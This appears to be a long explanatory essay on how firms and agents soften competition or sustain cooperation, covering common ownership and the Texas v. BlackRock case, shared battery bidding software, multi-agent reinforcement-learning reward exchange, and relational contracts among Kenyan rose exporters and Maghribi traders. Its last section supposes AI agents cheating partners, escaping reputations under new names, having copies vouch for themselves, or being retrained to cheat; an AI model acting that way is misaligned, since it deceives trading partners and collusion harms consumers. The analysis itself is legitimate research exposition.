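Common owners can influence a company by voting their shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street sided with the management of the chemical company DuPont against Nelson Peltz, an investor who reportedly wanted faster revenue growth. The three also owned shares in DuPont's competitors, which would have lost some of those sales. They could equally have thought that Peltz had a bad plan, and the vote alone doesn't reveal their reason. Nathan Shekita collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened, including some in which investors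 used airlines' public earnings calls to urge them to cut capacity. BlackRock reported discussions with more than 2,500 companies in 2023.

Common ownership may weaken competition even if funds never ask managers to compete less. Managers may avoid the unpleasant work of competing hard unless their pay rewards them for winning. A founder with all his money in one airline would insist on such pay, but a fund that owns shares across the industry has less reason to. Ederer, Schmalz and two co-authors found that chief executives' wealth depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is high. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership reduces the link by 10.5%. They found the same pattern when a company's competitors joined the S&P 500, which makes index funds buy the competitors' shares for reasons unrelated to executives' pay.

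This way of softening competition is hard for a court to punish, since the fund has only approved a manager's ordinary salary. It is also wasteful because managers under less pressure let costs rise, whereas a merged agent could raise prices and still run both airlines efficiently.

Directors who sit on two companies' boards link them more directly. American law generally forbids anyone from being a director of two competitors, but in 2016, 16% of S&P 1500 companies shared a director with another company in the same narrow industry category. One study found that prices and profit margins rose after a company first shared a director with a competitor. Such directors may also bring useful experience, and companies can share them without sharing a large shareholder.

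### Texas v. BlackRock

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. Two more states joined later. The three together owned 25–34% of each of seven coal producers and smaller parts of two others, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2025). The states say that the nine companies cut their combined output by 18–19% between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21–25%. They also say that privately held producers in one of the two coal markets mined more in response to the higher prices.

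American competition law exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them to reduce competition. The fund managers claimed this exemption. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission replied that the exemption covers most index investing and ordinary shareholder advocacy, but not using shares in competitors to encourage cuts in output across a market. On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. He had to assume at that stage that the states' allegations were true, and he still called one of the questions "a close call", according to the legal news service MLex.

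The case is a poor test of the profit-weight theory. The theory assumes that the funds want money and doesn't require any agreement among them, but the states allege that the three agreed to act together out of concern about the climate. The output figures don't identify a cause either, because the period includes the pandemic and its aftermath. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) attributes the fall in coal production to cheaper renewable energy and gives BlackRock and State Street a strong chance of winning.

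Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting it had broken the law. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises the conditions, which last five years. Vanguard may not urge companies to reduce their carbon emissions or threaten to sell their shares to get its way. When it votes or talks to companies, its only aim must be the best long-term returns for the investors in each fund.

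The settlement restricts how Vanguard can influence companies but leaves its shareholdings alone. A fund that owns all the large coal producers might well earn its best returns if they produced less coal, so the duty to seek those returns doesn't remove the incentive to favor lower output. The settlement also doesn't prevent Vanguard from approving salaries that give managers little reason to compete.

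BlackRock and State Street did not settle, and in March 2026 they asked the judge to reject part of the states' case. In May they argued that too many other markets lie between their investments and the price of household electricity, according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, is now abandoning some of his lawsuits and that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, will review all of them. Even if Texas withdrew from this case, twelve other states could continue. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, also warned fund managers that joining forces to influence companies could bring extra scrutiny, according to Law360's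 *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

### Batteries that share a bidding program

Firms may also give weight to a rival's profit when they have no owners in common. Large batteries on Australia's electricity grid charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, usually in the evening. Their owners can change their offers every five minutes, too often for people to work out by hand, so most rely on software from an outside company. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, matched the batteries to their software and found that two programs, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran two thirds of the battery capacity he could match.

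Batteries on the same program make similar offers, but this alone doesn't show that the program protects their joint profit. They might be responding to the same news about scarce power. Eschenbaum therefore looked for sales that a battery had passed up. He took power that a battery had offered at too high a price to sell, lowered the offer to the market price, and recalculated the entire market. He also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth later, since a battery may hold power back to sell at a better time.

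Suppose the lower offer would have earned the battery's owner 100 more but cost other owners on the same program 150 by lowering the market price. An owner who cared only about its own profit would have made the offer. Holding the power back makes sense only if λ is at least 100/150, or about 0.67.

Eschenbaum's estimate of λ is close to 1 in the evening peak when a program controls roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30%, he finds no sign that the program accounts for its other batteries when it operates one of them. Above 70%, a single owner has most of the program's capacity, so there are too few separate owners for the test. Where he finds the effect, an average of 2.2 separate firms own the program's batteries priced near the market price, and 83% of the benefit to other batteries goes to a different firm from the one whose battery is held back.

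Chance is an unlikely explanation. Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups from similar batteries on different programs, and none explained the missed sales as well as the real group did. The effect appears mainly in offers revised within fifteen minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate, so these aren't ordinary mistakes that look deliberate only in hindsight. A program that always held back too much power might produce some of the same evidence, but it would presumably do so below the 30% threshold too. The test can't show whether anyone designed the software to protect other customers' profits.

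The cost to consumers is about $5.5 million a year, assuming all the other offers would have stayed the same. The cost will probably grow as companies install more batteries. A regulator who looked only at ownership would count these firms as independent competitors.

The battery owners' coalition is weaker than the airline shareholders' because each owner can change its software. An owner that left could sell at the high evening price while the others continued to hold back. If a program controlled 35% of the relevant capacity and an owner with 6% moved to a small supplier, the program's share would fall to 29%, below the threshold, and the higher prices might disappear for everyone, including the owner that left.

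## Reinforcement-learning agents that exchange rewards

The battery owners never agreed to protect each other's profits, and any of them could change its software. Computer scientists have also studied programs that agree to share what they earn, and most of this work uses reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to repeat the ones that brought the most reward. The agent is selfish if its reward counts only its own gains, so two identical agents can have different goals, as copies A and B do.

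A common test is a simple video game called Cleanup. Agents move around a map with apples on one side and a river on the other, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in the river, which slows the growth of new apples and eventually stops it. An agent can clear the waste only by going to the river, where there are no apples.

Suppose one of seven agents in a game can either pick 2 apples or spend the same time clearing waste, which would let 7 more apples grow. If each agent picks one of the 7, the cleaner ends up 1 apple worse off and the other six gain 1 each. So every agent waits for another to clean, and the apples stop growing.

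### A rule that any agent can veto

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation to games like this. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. If any other agent vetoes the rule, they all play the original game. Otherwise, the rule binds everyone, and the program that runs the game makes the transfers.

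In the apple example, the rule could make each of the other six agents give the cleaner 0.25. The cleaner would then gain 0.5 instead of losing 1, and the others would still gain 0.75 each, so no agent would have a reason to veto the rule.

A similar rule works in the dilemma of the two copies, where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The rule requires a lone defector to give 2.5 of its reward to the cooperator, so both end up with 2.5. A then does better by cooperating, whether B cooperates (3 against 2.5) or defects (2.5 against 1).

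In their main theorem, Christoffersen and his colleagues prove that selfish agents will maximise their combined reward if they can choose from a rich enough range of contracts. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing its own plan at any point in the game. The equilibrium condition rules out empty threats, such as a threat to veto a contract that the agent would be better off accepting.

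Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and A proposes the contract. B expects 1 without a contract, so it will accept any contract that leaves it with at least 1. A can propose that B give it 2 whatever happens, and that an agent that defects alone also give the other 2.5. Both still do best by cooperating, and A ends up with 5 and B with 1. A keeps everything beyond B's 1, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

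The theorem assumes that every agent can see the full state of the game and that only one agent proposes contracts. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose them, since each may use its proposal to get a larger share for itself. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), also gives the weaker result that a wider range of possible contracts leads to a higher total reward when agents see only part of the game.

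The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Contracts raised the agents' total reward, but learning to negotiate was difficult because an agent that has never played under a good contract can't know that it should accept one. The agents therefore practised under many different contracts before learning which to propose or accept. They chose from a menu of numerical rules that the researchers had written, whereas language models can draft contracts in ordinary words.

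In the two-agent example, the proposer takes the whole gain. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) looked for a fairer division in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*. Their contracts come from a principal who doesn't play the game, much like the outsider in Holmström's team. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, the principal pays agents according to the reward they collect and keeps the rest. An agent that accepts the contract bears the cost of its work, while one that rejects it does nothing and gets nothing.

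The principal learned to equalise what the agents ended up with by offering them all the same simple contract, without reducing overall performance. But it did so because the researchers had made fairness one of its aims. A purely selfish principal would have no reason to pay agents more than the minimum they would accept.

### Keeping 60% and exchanging the rest

A contract that rewards cleaning has to define cleaning, and someone has to observe who did it. Agents can avoid both problems by exchanging a fixed fraction of all their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how much agents have to exchange for cooperation to be in each agent's interest. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every agent does best by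 cooperating whatever the others do.

If the two copies earn r_A and r_B before the exchange, A ends up with

s·r_A + (1 − s)·r_B.

When both cooperate, A gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3. If A alone defects, it earns 5 and B earns nothing, so A ends up with 5s. Cooperation is therefore the best reply to a cooperator when

3 ≥ 5s, or s ≤ 0.6.

If B defects instead, A gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when s ≤ 0.8. The first condition is stricter, so s* is 0.6. Each copy has to give away 40% of its reward, less than the 50% of full pooling. At exactly 0.6, A is indifferent if B cooperates, so in practice the copies would exchange slightly more.

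An agent that keeps 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.4 of the other agent's values the other's reward two thirds as much as its own. This is also the threshold for the profit weight λ in this dilemma. The copies reach this weight by agreement, without an outside investor who holds shares in both.

### Why larger groups usually have to share more

Willis and colleagues use a slightly milder dilemma, in which an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the others a total of 3 by cooperating. Suppose n agents play it and the benefit of cooperation spreads evenly over the group. A defector keeps s of the 1 it gains. But the other agents earn 3 less between them, and it would have received a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of that. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 3(1 − s)/(n − 1), which gives

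s* = 3/(n + 2).

| Number of agents | Share kept, benefit spread evenly | Share kept, each agent helps one neighbour | Share kept under full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 7 | 33% | 75% | 14% |
| 31 | 9% | 75% | 3% |

Agents can keep 75% of their rewards in the third column because they don't have to share equally with everyone. If they stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next, each agent needs to share only with the neighbour who helps it, giving that neighbour a quarter of its reward. A defector then keeps three quarters of the 1 it gains but loses a quarter of the 3 its neighbour would have earned, so it gains nothing overall, however long the ring is. Members of a large coalition can keep most of what they earn if each of them affects only a few others.

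When agents influence one another in an irregular pattern, a computer has to work out who should give rewards to whom. Willis and colleagues' method checks every combination of choices, and its running time roughly triples with each extra agent. A laptop took 86 seconds to run it for 17 agents, so 30 agents would take more than four years at that rate.

Agents with unequal stakes may also disagree about how to divide the rewards they give up. Suppose all of A's rewards in the milder dilemma are three times as large as B's, so cooperation earns A 9 and B 3. To make cooperation the best choice for both, each can agree to keep only half of its own reward. A then gives up 4.5, but B needs only 0.5 of that as an incentive to cooperate. A can't take back the other 4 unconditionally, because it would then be tempted to defect again. If B gets the 4, both finish with 6, and A may well object. Willis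 and colleagues suggest giving it to a third party, which they call the lawyer, who returns some of it to agents that cooperated. If the lawyer returns 2 to each, A finishes with 8 and B with 4.

Some agents may refuse to exchange rewards. In the game of Chicken, each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates, but joint defection is the worst outcome for both. With the payoffs Willis and colleagues use, a player who is sure the other will cooperate expects 4 from defecting but only 3 under the exchange, so it refuses. If both players are sure of this, both defect and get nothing.

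### A full-time cleaner who picks no apples

Cleanup is too complicated for an exact calculation of its self-interest level, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained seven agents that were at first completely selfish, then lowered, step by step, the share of its own reward that each agent kept. Their estimate was the largest share that still produced a total reward close to the best they had seen.

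They found that each agent could keep between 25% and 29% of its reward. In Commons Harvest, a game in which agents are tempted to pick so many apples that none grow back, the range was 29% to 33%. Total reward in that game rose sharply across the range, from 295 when agents kept 33% to 540 when they kept 29%. The estimates come from five training runs per game and might shift with longer training, but both ranges are well above the 14% that seven agents would each keep under full pooling.

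In one recording of Cleanup, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared, returning only when the apples ran out. After the agents began exchanging rewards, one of them became a full-time cleaner, though no contract required it to. It picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

When Willis and colleagues trained agents again without gradually lowering their shares, groups at the estimated self-interest level earned more than groups that pooled everything. The researchers suggest that pooling makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and may produce lazy agents that rely on the others' work. This disadvantage comes from how the agents learn, so it might not apply to a merged agent that could plan for the whole group.

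Such an agent would also have an advantage, as results from Commons Harvest illustrate. One agent playing alone collected more apples than seven agents who pooled their rewards. All seven would have been better off if one had played as the lone agent did while the other six stood in an empty corner. They had the same goal but still got in each other's way, which supports Hanson's objection that shared values don't guarantee good coordination.

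In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, individual and group interests turned out to align, although they seemed to conflict. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent eventually does better by eating green ones. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned this, but agents that began in the full group did not. Exchanging rewards didn't raise the total reward for the agents that had learned this, because they already had a selfish reason to eat green mushrooms.

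### Choosing whether to share

In the experiments above, the researchers fixed the share of reward that agents kept, but Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let the agents decide it in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*. Two agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma in which each lost 1 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and the other lost 3.

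When the agents could choose each round whether to split their rewards, and a split required both to agree, they learned to defect and not to share. Either agent could withdraw from sharing while defecting, so an agreement to share was not binding.

The agents cooperated when they could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards. Each agent began with all of its own shares, and both had to agree to make or reverse a swap, so an agent that planned to defect couldn't first take its shares back. The Dutch East India Company similarly prevented its investors from withdrawing their capital. The agents learned slowly, and with the larger of two trade sizes they drifted towards defection before returning to cooperation. With the smaller size, each ended up with about 40% of its own rewards and 60% of the other's. By the method above, giving away a third would have been enough.

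Kölle and colleagues also tried a small version of Cleanup with two agents. Before each game, each agent named the share of its own reward it wanted to keep, and the higher figure applied to both, so either could refuse to share by naming 100%. With shares, one agent learned to clean and the other to pick apples. Agents without shares earned almost nothing. It is unclear whether the arrangement would have lasted.

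Sharing works much less well when one agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others contribute. In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 producers. Each producer chose how much to make and how much of its reward to give away, and the program divided that share equally among the others. The total reward rose with the number of producers that shared, but those that kept everything earned more than those that gave. The producers had no memory, so they couldn't respond to a free rider by giving less next time.

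The timing of the gifts matters. Belzner and colleagues' producers chose their gifts and their output at the same time. If copy A instead commits 40% of its reward to B before they play, and B commits nothing, A will still defect, since it keeps 60% of whatever it earns. B gets 2 by cooperating, which is 40% of A's 5, and only 1.4 by defecting. B therefore cooperates and A keeps 3, so both get more than the 1 each would have had without the commitment. B could raise its own reward to 3 by making the same commitment, and A would still get 3.

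But this depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, the share needed would be 25%. If only A committed that share, B would do better by defecting, and A would be left with 0.75, less than if it had committed nothing. A contract that takes effect only when both agents accept it removes this risk.

### The environment makes every payment

The program that runs the game enforces every transfer in these experiments. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, an agent can veto a contract before it takes effect, but afterwards it can't refuse to transfer rewards, hide its apples or leave. The studies therefore test whether a binding agreement would give selfish agents a reason to cooperate, without testing how it could be enforced.

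A small amount of cheating can stop an exchange from sustaining cooperation. Suppose the two copies each keep 60% of their rewards and exchange the other 40%, but A can hide 10% of whatever it earns before the program divides it. A then gets 3.12 if both cooperate and 3.20 if it defects while B cooperates, so it defects. The copies could restore cooperation by exchanging 45%, but only if they knew roughly how much A was hiding.

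Willis and colleagues leave open how agents would bind themselves. They mention courts, smart contracts (blockchain programs that pay automatically when certain conditions hold), and agents acting through programs that can inspect each other before they play. A smart contract can move only the money it controls, so it couldn't stop A from hiding income elsewhere.

The method also needs a common currency that every agent values equally. Game designers can provide one by adding and subtracting rewards, since an agent values a point the same wherever it comes from. But if A only wants the computer for itself, a share of B's time on the machine is worth something to A only if A can trade that share for time of its own.

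In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), agents reward each other by exchanging tokens. Some of the tests include agents that cheat by deviating from the exchange procedure, or messages that fail to arrive. This is closer to a world without an automatic enforcer, although the agents follow a fixed procedure and don't negotiate a contract.

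*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that binding transfers change agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice. It has selfish agents commit to actions instead of paying each other. For example, an agent in Cleanup could promise to clean if another promised to clean later. This removes the need for a common currency, but there still has to be a way to make the second agent clean when its turn comes.

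## Kenyan rose exporters and Maghribi traders: agreements kept without a court

Economists call an agreement a relational contract when the parties keep it without an outside enforcer because future dealings are worth more to them than cheating today. For example, an agent that has cleaned the river can't force its partner to clean in return, but it can refuse to clean again. If the partner will need clean water for a long time, losing that help may be worse for the partner than doing a day's work.

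### When tomorrow outweighs today

Suppose the two copies share the computer every day instead of once. Each promises to keep to its own hours as long as the other does, and never to cooperate again after a breach. Whether A keeps its word depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received tomorrow. A unit received the day after tomorrow is worth δ², and so on, so one unit on every future day is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. This total is 1 if δ is 0.5 and 9 if δ is 0.9.

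The agreement holds if

gain from cheating today ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (value of cooperating per period − outside option per period).

In the copies' dilemma, a copy that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 today but loses 3 − 1 = 2 on every later day, when both defect and get 1 each. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 0.5. A copy that values tomorrow at least half as much as today will cooperate for purely selfish reasons, provided it expects the other to cooperate too. If each expects the other to defect, both still defect every day.

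The risk that the dealings will end also lowers δ. If A values a unit tomorrow at 0.99 but the copies have only a 50% chance of dealing again, its effective δ is 0.495 and the agreement fails.

Ending cooperation forever hurts the victim as much as the cheat, so after a breach both would rather forgive. If A expects B to forgive, the threat won't deter A from cheating. The copies can avoid this by agreeing to resume cooperation once the cheat has paid the victim 4. With δ at 0.6, a payment of 4 tomorrow costs 2.4 today, which is more than the 2 gained by cheating. The cheat would still pay, because resuming cooperation is worth 5, and the victim has no reason to waive the money.

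### Promised bonuses

An employer who promises a bonus for good work that no court could measure faces the same temptation as A. Suppose the employer and the worker produce 10 a month more together than they would apart, the employer keeps all of it, and δ is 0.8. The future of the job is then worth 40 to the employer, who might honour a promised bonus of 40 but would rather lose the worker than pay 50. Nobody would therefore believe a promise of 50.

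In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) works out the best arrangements under this ceiling, which often keep the same terms in every period. If the employer sees only results and not effort, the best contract has two levels of pay, because a limited reward motivates most when the worker gets either all of it or none. If only the worker knows how hard the job is each day, the employer would like to ask for more effort on easy days and pay more for it. But the ceiling may prevent pay from varying enough, and the best contract can then ask for the same inefficient level of effort every day.

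A good outside option gets an agent a larger share of a deal that a court will enforce, but it can destroy a relational contract. Let δ be 0.6, so that a unit on every future day is worth 1.5 today. The copies cooperate, because cheating gains 2 today but loses 2 on every future day, which is worth 1.5 × 2 = 3 today. Suppose each then finds a slower machine that it could use alone, worth 2 a day. Cheating now loses only 1 on every future day, worth 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 today, so neither can trust the other. They end up with 2 each instead of 3, which leaves both worse off than if the slower machines did not exist.

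A court can do the same damage by enforcing a crude timetable worth 2 a day to each copy. The copies could then fall back on the timetable after a breach, so the better informal arrangement would collapse. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found this effect in a model of a firm that combines enforceable pay with a promised bonus. The idea came from Lincoln Electric, an American company that paid workers for each piece they made and added a discretionary bonus for things like quality and cooperation. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (2022), Gibbons, Baker and Murphy say they had not expected that a mediocre formal contract could rule out every relational one.

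Better formal contracts can also strengthen informal promises. If piece-rate pay alone is too crude to keep a worker, a better measure of output makes the job more valuable without improving what the firm and worker would have after a breach, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. Improving a court or a measuring device therefore helps while the formal contract is too poor to work alone, but may do harm once the contract is just good enough to do so.

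Ownership also changes who is tempted to break the agreement. Suppose a supplier makes a part each month for a promised payment of 6. If the customer owns the machine and the parts it makes, it can keep the part and save the 6. If the supplier owns them, it can sell the part to somebody else, gaining 2 when outsiders pay 8, or 9 when they pay 15. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) therefore argue in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that companies should choose the owner who makes the informal agreement easiest to keep. In this example, the customer should own the machine if outside prices sometimes reach 15, because the supplier could then gain more by breaking the agreement than the customer could.

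The managers of business alliances whom Gibbons and colleagues interviewed worried most about adapting to unforeseen events that no contract covered. Much like the businessmen Coase met in 1932, they rarely mentioned the need to protect investment, which is the purpose of assigning ownership in the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore. Judy Lewent, then chief financial officer of the drug company Merck, said that in its best deals "we put the contract in a drawer and build a relationship on top."

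### The temptation to sell roses elsewhere

Relational contracts are hard to study because nobody writes down what the future of a relationship is worth. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, estimated this value from Kenyan rose exports. Kenya's growers can send roses to the Dutch auctions, which inspect them, sell them to the highest bidder and collect the money. Growers can also supply a foreign wholesaler directly, usually at a price fixed for the season.

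Courts are little use in direct sales. A wholesaler can claim that the roses arrived wilted and refuse to pay, and the roses don't last long enough to serve as evidence. Of the 74 growers in the survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on volume, quality or delivery dates.

Suppose a grower has promised a wholesaler 100,000 roses at 10 cents each, and the auction price rises to 25 cents before Valentine's Day. The grower could make another €15,000 by selling them at auction. If it delivers them anyway, keeping the relationship must be worth at least €15,000 to it. The wholesaler could take the roses without paying the €10,000 it owes, so if it does pay, the relationship must be worth at least €10,000 to it. The relationship must therefore be worth at least €25,000 to the two of them combined, which is what the roses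 would have fetched at auction.

Macchiavello and Morjaria made this calculation from customs records, using the week of the season when each relationship faced its greatest temptation. For about 40% of relationships, that was the week of Valentine's Day. The average relationship was worth at least 384% of its average weekly revenue, or nearly four weeks' sales. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* states the principle as "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist." The estimate is a minimum because a relationship might have survived a larger temptation than any it faced.

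The records also suggest that the lack of a court reduces trade. If partners are already trading as many roses as the future value of their relationship can protect, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price should force them to trade about 10% fewer, so that the temptation to break the agreement stays the same. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate a fall of 9.4%, though the data would also fit a fall of anywhere between about 2% and 17%. Relationships did not end more often in weeks when auction prices were high, which suggests that partners kept their orders small enough to avoid a breakdown. A single owner of the farm and the wholesale business would not have had to limit trade in this way.

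In Levin's theory the best terms stay the same from one season to the next, whereas these relationships became more valuable with age. A relationship with 10% more past shipments was worth about 6% more, even when Macchiavello and Morjaria compared the same partners at different times. They think buyers were learning which growers they could rely on. If half of all new growers never fail and the other half fail on one shipment in ten, the chance that a grower is reliable rises from 50% to 74% after 10 successful deliveries, and to 96% after 30. As the buyer becomes more confident, future trade with the grower is worth more, so the two can safely trade larger quantities.

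### Who got their roses in January 2008

At the end of December 2007, Kenya's disputed presidential election set off ethnic violence in several regions, including some with rose farms. None of the 74 growers had expected the violence. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. They couldn't fill all their orders, so they had to choose which buyers to disappoint.

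Auction sales by growers in the affected regions fell by about half, but their deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16%, even though auction prices were higher than most wholesalers' prices at the time. A grower interested only in that month's income would have sent its remaining roses to auction.

The growers also tried to keep picking, which could mean hiring guards or housing threatened workers in camps on the farm. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, found that firms with direct buyers lost less production and fewer workers. This may partly be because better-run firms are more likely to have direct buyers, although the difference in lost workers remained after the 2015 study controlled for farm size, location and workforce make-up.

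Growers delivered most reliably to direct buyers in relationships of middling age and less reliably in newer and older ones, with the peak at about 500 past shipments. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that a new relationship is worth little to the grower, while in a very old one the grower has already proved itself, so a missed delivery hardly changes the buyer's opinion. Old partners may also have agreed to be patient with each other. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue against this kind of mutual insurance because, up to the peak, more valuable relationships were more reliable. That argument doesn't cover the oldest quarter of relationships, where reliability fell.

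The buyers didn't offer to pay more for delivery during the violence. A grower would have had no reason to believe such a promise if the two were already trading as much as their relationship could protect. In the affected regions, 16 of the 94 relationships ended before the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Reliable growers were more likely to keep their buyers. Some other growers may have lost good partners because a buyer in Europe couldn't tell whether a grower had been careless or had no workers.

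### The Maghribi traders' boycott

If two parties deal only occasionally, the threat to stop dealing is weak. Suppose an agent in Sicily sells goods for four Egyptian merchants in turn, one each season. Honest work earns him 1 a season more than his next best living, stealing a cargo would gain him 3, and his δ is 0.8 a season. If only the merchant he robs would stop hiring him, he would lose one season's work in four, worth about 0.7 today, so he steals. If all four would stop hiring him, he would lose work worth 4, so he stays honest.

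The economic historian Avner Greif believes that a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business this way around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he used letters and other documents from the geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue, to argue that they formed a coalition whose members hired each other as agents overseas and would all refuse to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them.

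Even merchants who had lost nothing had a reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by stealing again, so a merchant would need to pay him more to keep him honest than he would pay an agent with a good reputation. The boycott can therefore hold among self-interested merchants, as long as they hear of the theft and believe the report.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie dispute that the coalition existed. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows one, and that the Maghribi traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements informally.

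In his first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif tallied the documents' content and found that less than 1% of it concerned legal activity of any kind. In his second reply, *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), he again argued that reputation throughout the group was particularly important to the Maghribis, whereas Genoese merchants relied more on courts and on reputation between pairs of traders.

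Greif's count is weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect a court to rule against them often settle first, so a court can keep agents honest without appearing in many letters. An effective threat of boycott would also make boycotts rare, so the lack of clear examples doesn't refute Greif. Both sides describe traders who cared about their reputations among people they knew. They disagree about whether the whole group would act against a cheat, and that threat is what would let strangers within the group trust each other.

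Even if Greif is right, a boycott depends on a group small enough to share news and agree on who belongs. *The Clan and the City* (Greif and Tabellini 2012) describes a similar trade-off by comparing premodern China, where clans settled disputes and looked after their members, with Europe, where self-governing cities did so for people from many families. Clans spent less on enforcement because relatives felt obliged to each other. Cities needed formal procedures but could include far more people. The share of China's population living in cities of over 10,000 stayed at 3–4% from the eleventh century to the nineteenth, while Europe's rose from zero to 10%. China and Europe differed in too many other ways for these figures to show that clans held cities back, but the trade-off would apply equally to Hanson's clans of emulations.

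### Agents that can start again under a new name

Courts depend on relational contracts too, because judges and police officers have to find it worthwhile to do their jobs. Watson writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement." AI agents without a court would have to rely on self-enforcement directly, and several things that people can take for granted would change.

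A punishment deters only if it affects someone who cares about it. A self-interested copy that its operator will delete this evening, like one of Hanson's spurs, has a δ of 0, so no boycott can deter it. Customers would have to boycott every copy of that agent, or its operator.

This works only if customers can recognise the copies. An agent that can return under a new name escapes its reputation, unless newcomers have to pay something to get started. In the copies' dilemma, cheating gains 2 today and a new name requires a fee of F tomorrow, so with δ at 0.8, F must be at least 2.5 to deter cheating. Honest newcomers pay the fee too, but they can earn it back because cooperation brings them 2 more a day than defection. A long run of small, unprofitable orders has the same effect without anyone having to collect a fee, and Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that new exporters may have to operate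 at a loss until they have built a good reputation.

The victim also has to remember who cheated it. An agent that forgets everything at the end of each conversation can't refuse to deal with a cheat unless it consults a record. Software agents could share such a record in seconds, while the Maghribi traders had to wait for letters to cross the sea. But false accusations would spread just as fast, and an agent that can copy itself could have a hundred copies vouch for it.

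Retraining also makes a record less informative, because the record describes how an agent behaved before its developer changed it. Suppose 30 good deliveries have made a buyer 96% sure that an agent is reliable, and then the developer updates it. If the buyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the update has in effect produced a new agent, with even odds of being reliable, the buyer's confidence falls to 87%. A developer could also build up an agent's reputation and then deliberately retrain it to cheat. Buyers would be safer relying on the developer's reputation, provided the developer has other business to lose.

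A known end date is worse still. If both copies know that the computer will be scrapped on Friday, neither has a reason to cooperate on Friday. Thursday's behaviour then can't affect Friday's, so neither cooperates on Thursday, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. An agent whose developer has announced its shutdown date is in this position, unless a successor inherits its reputation and it cares what happens to the successor. An uncertain end date does less harm, because it only lowers δ.

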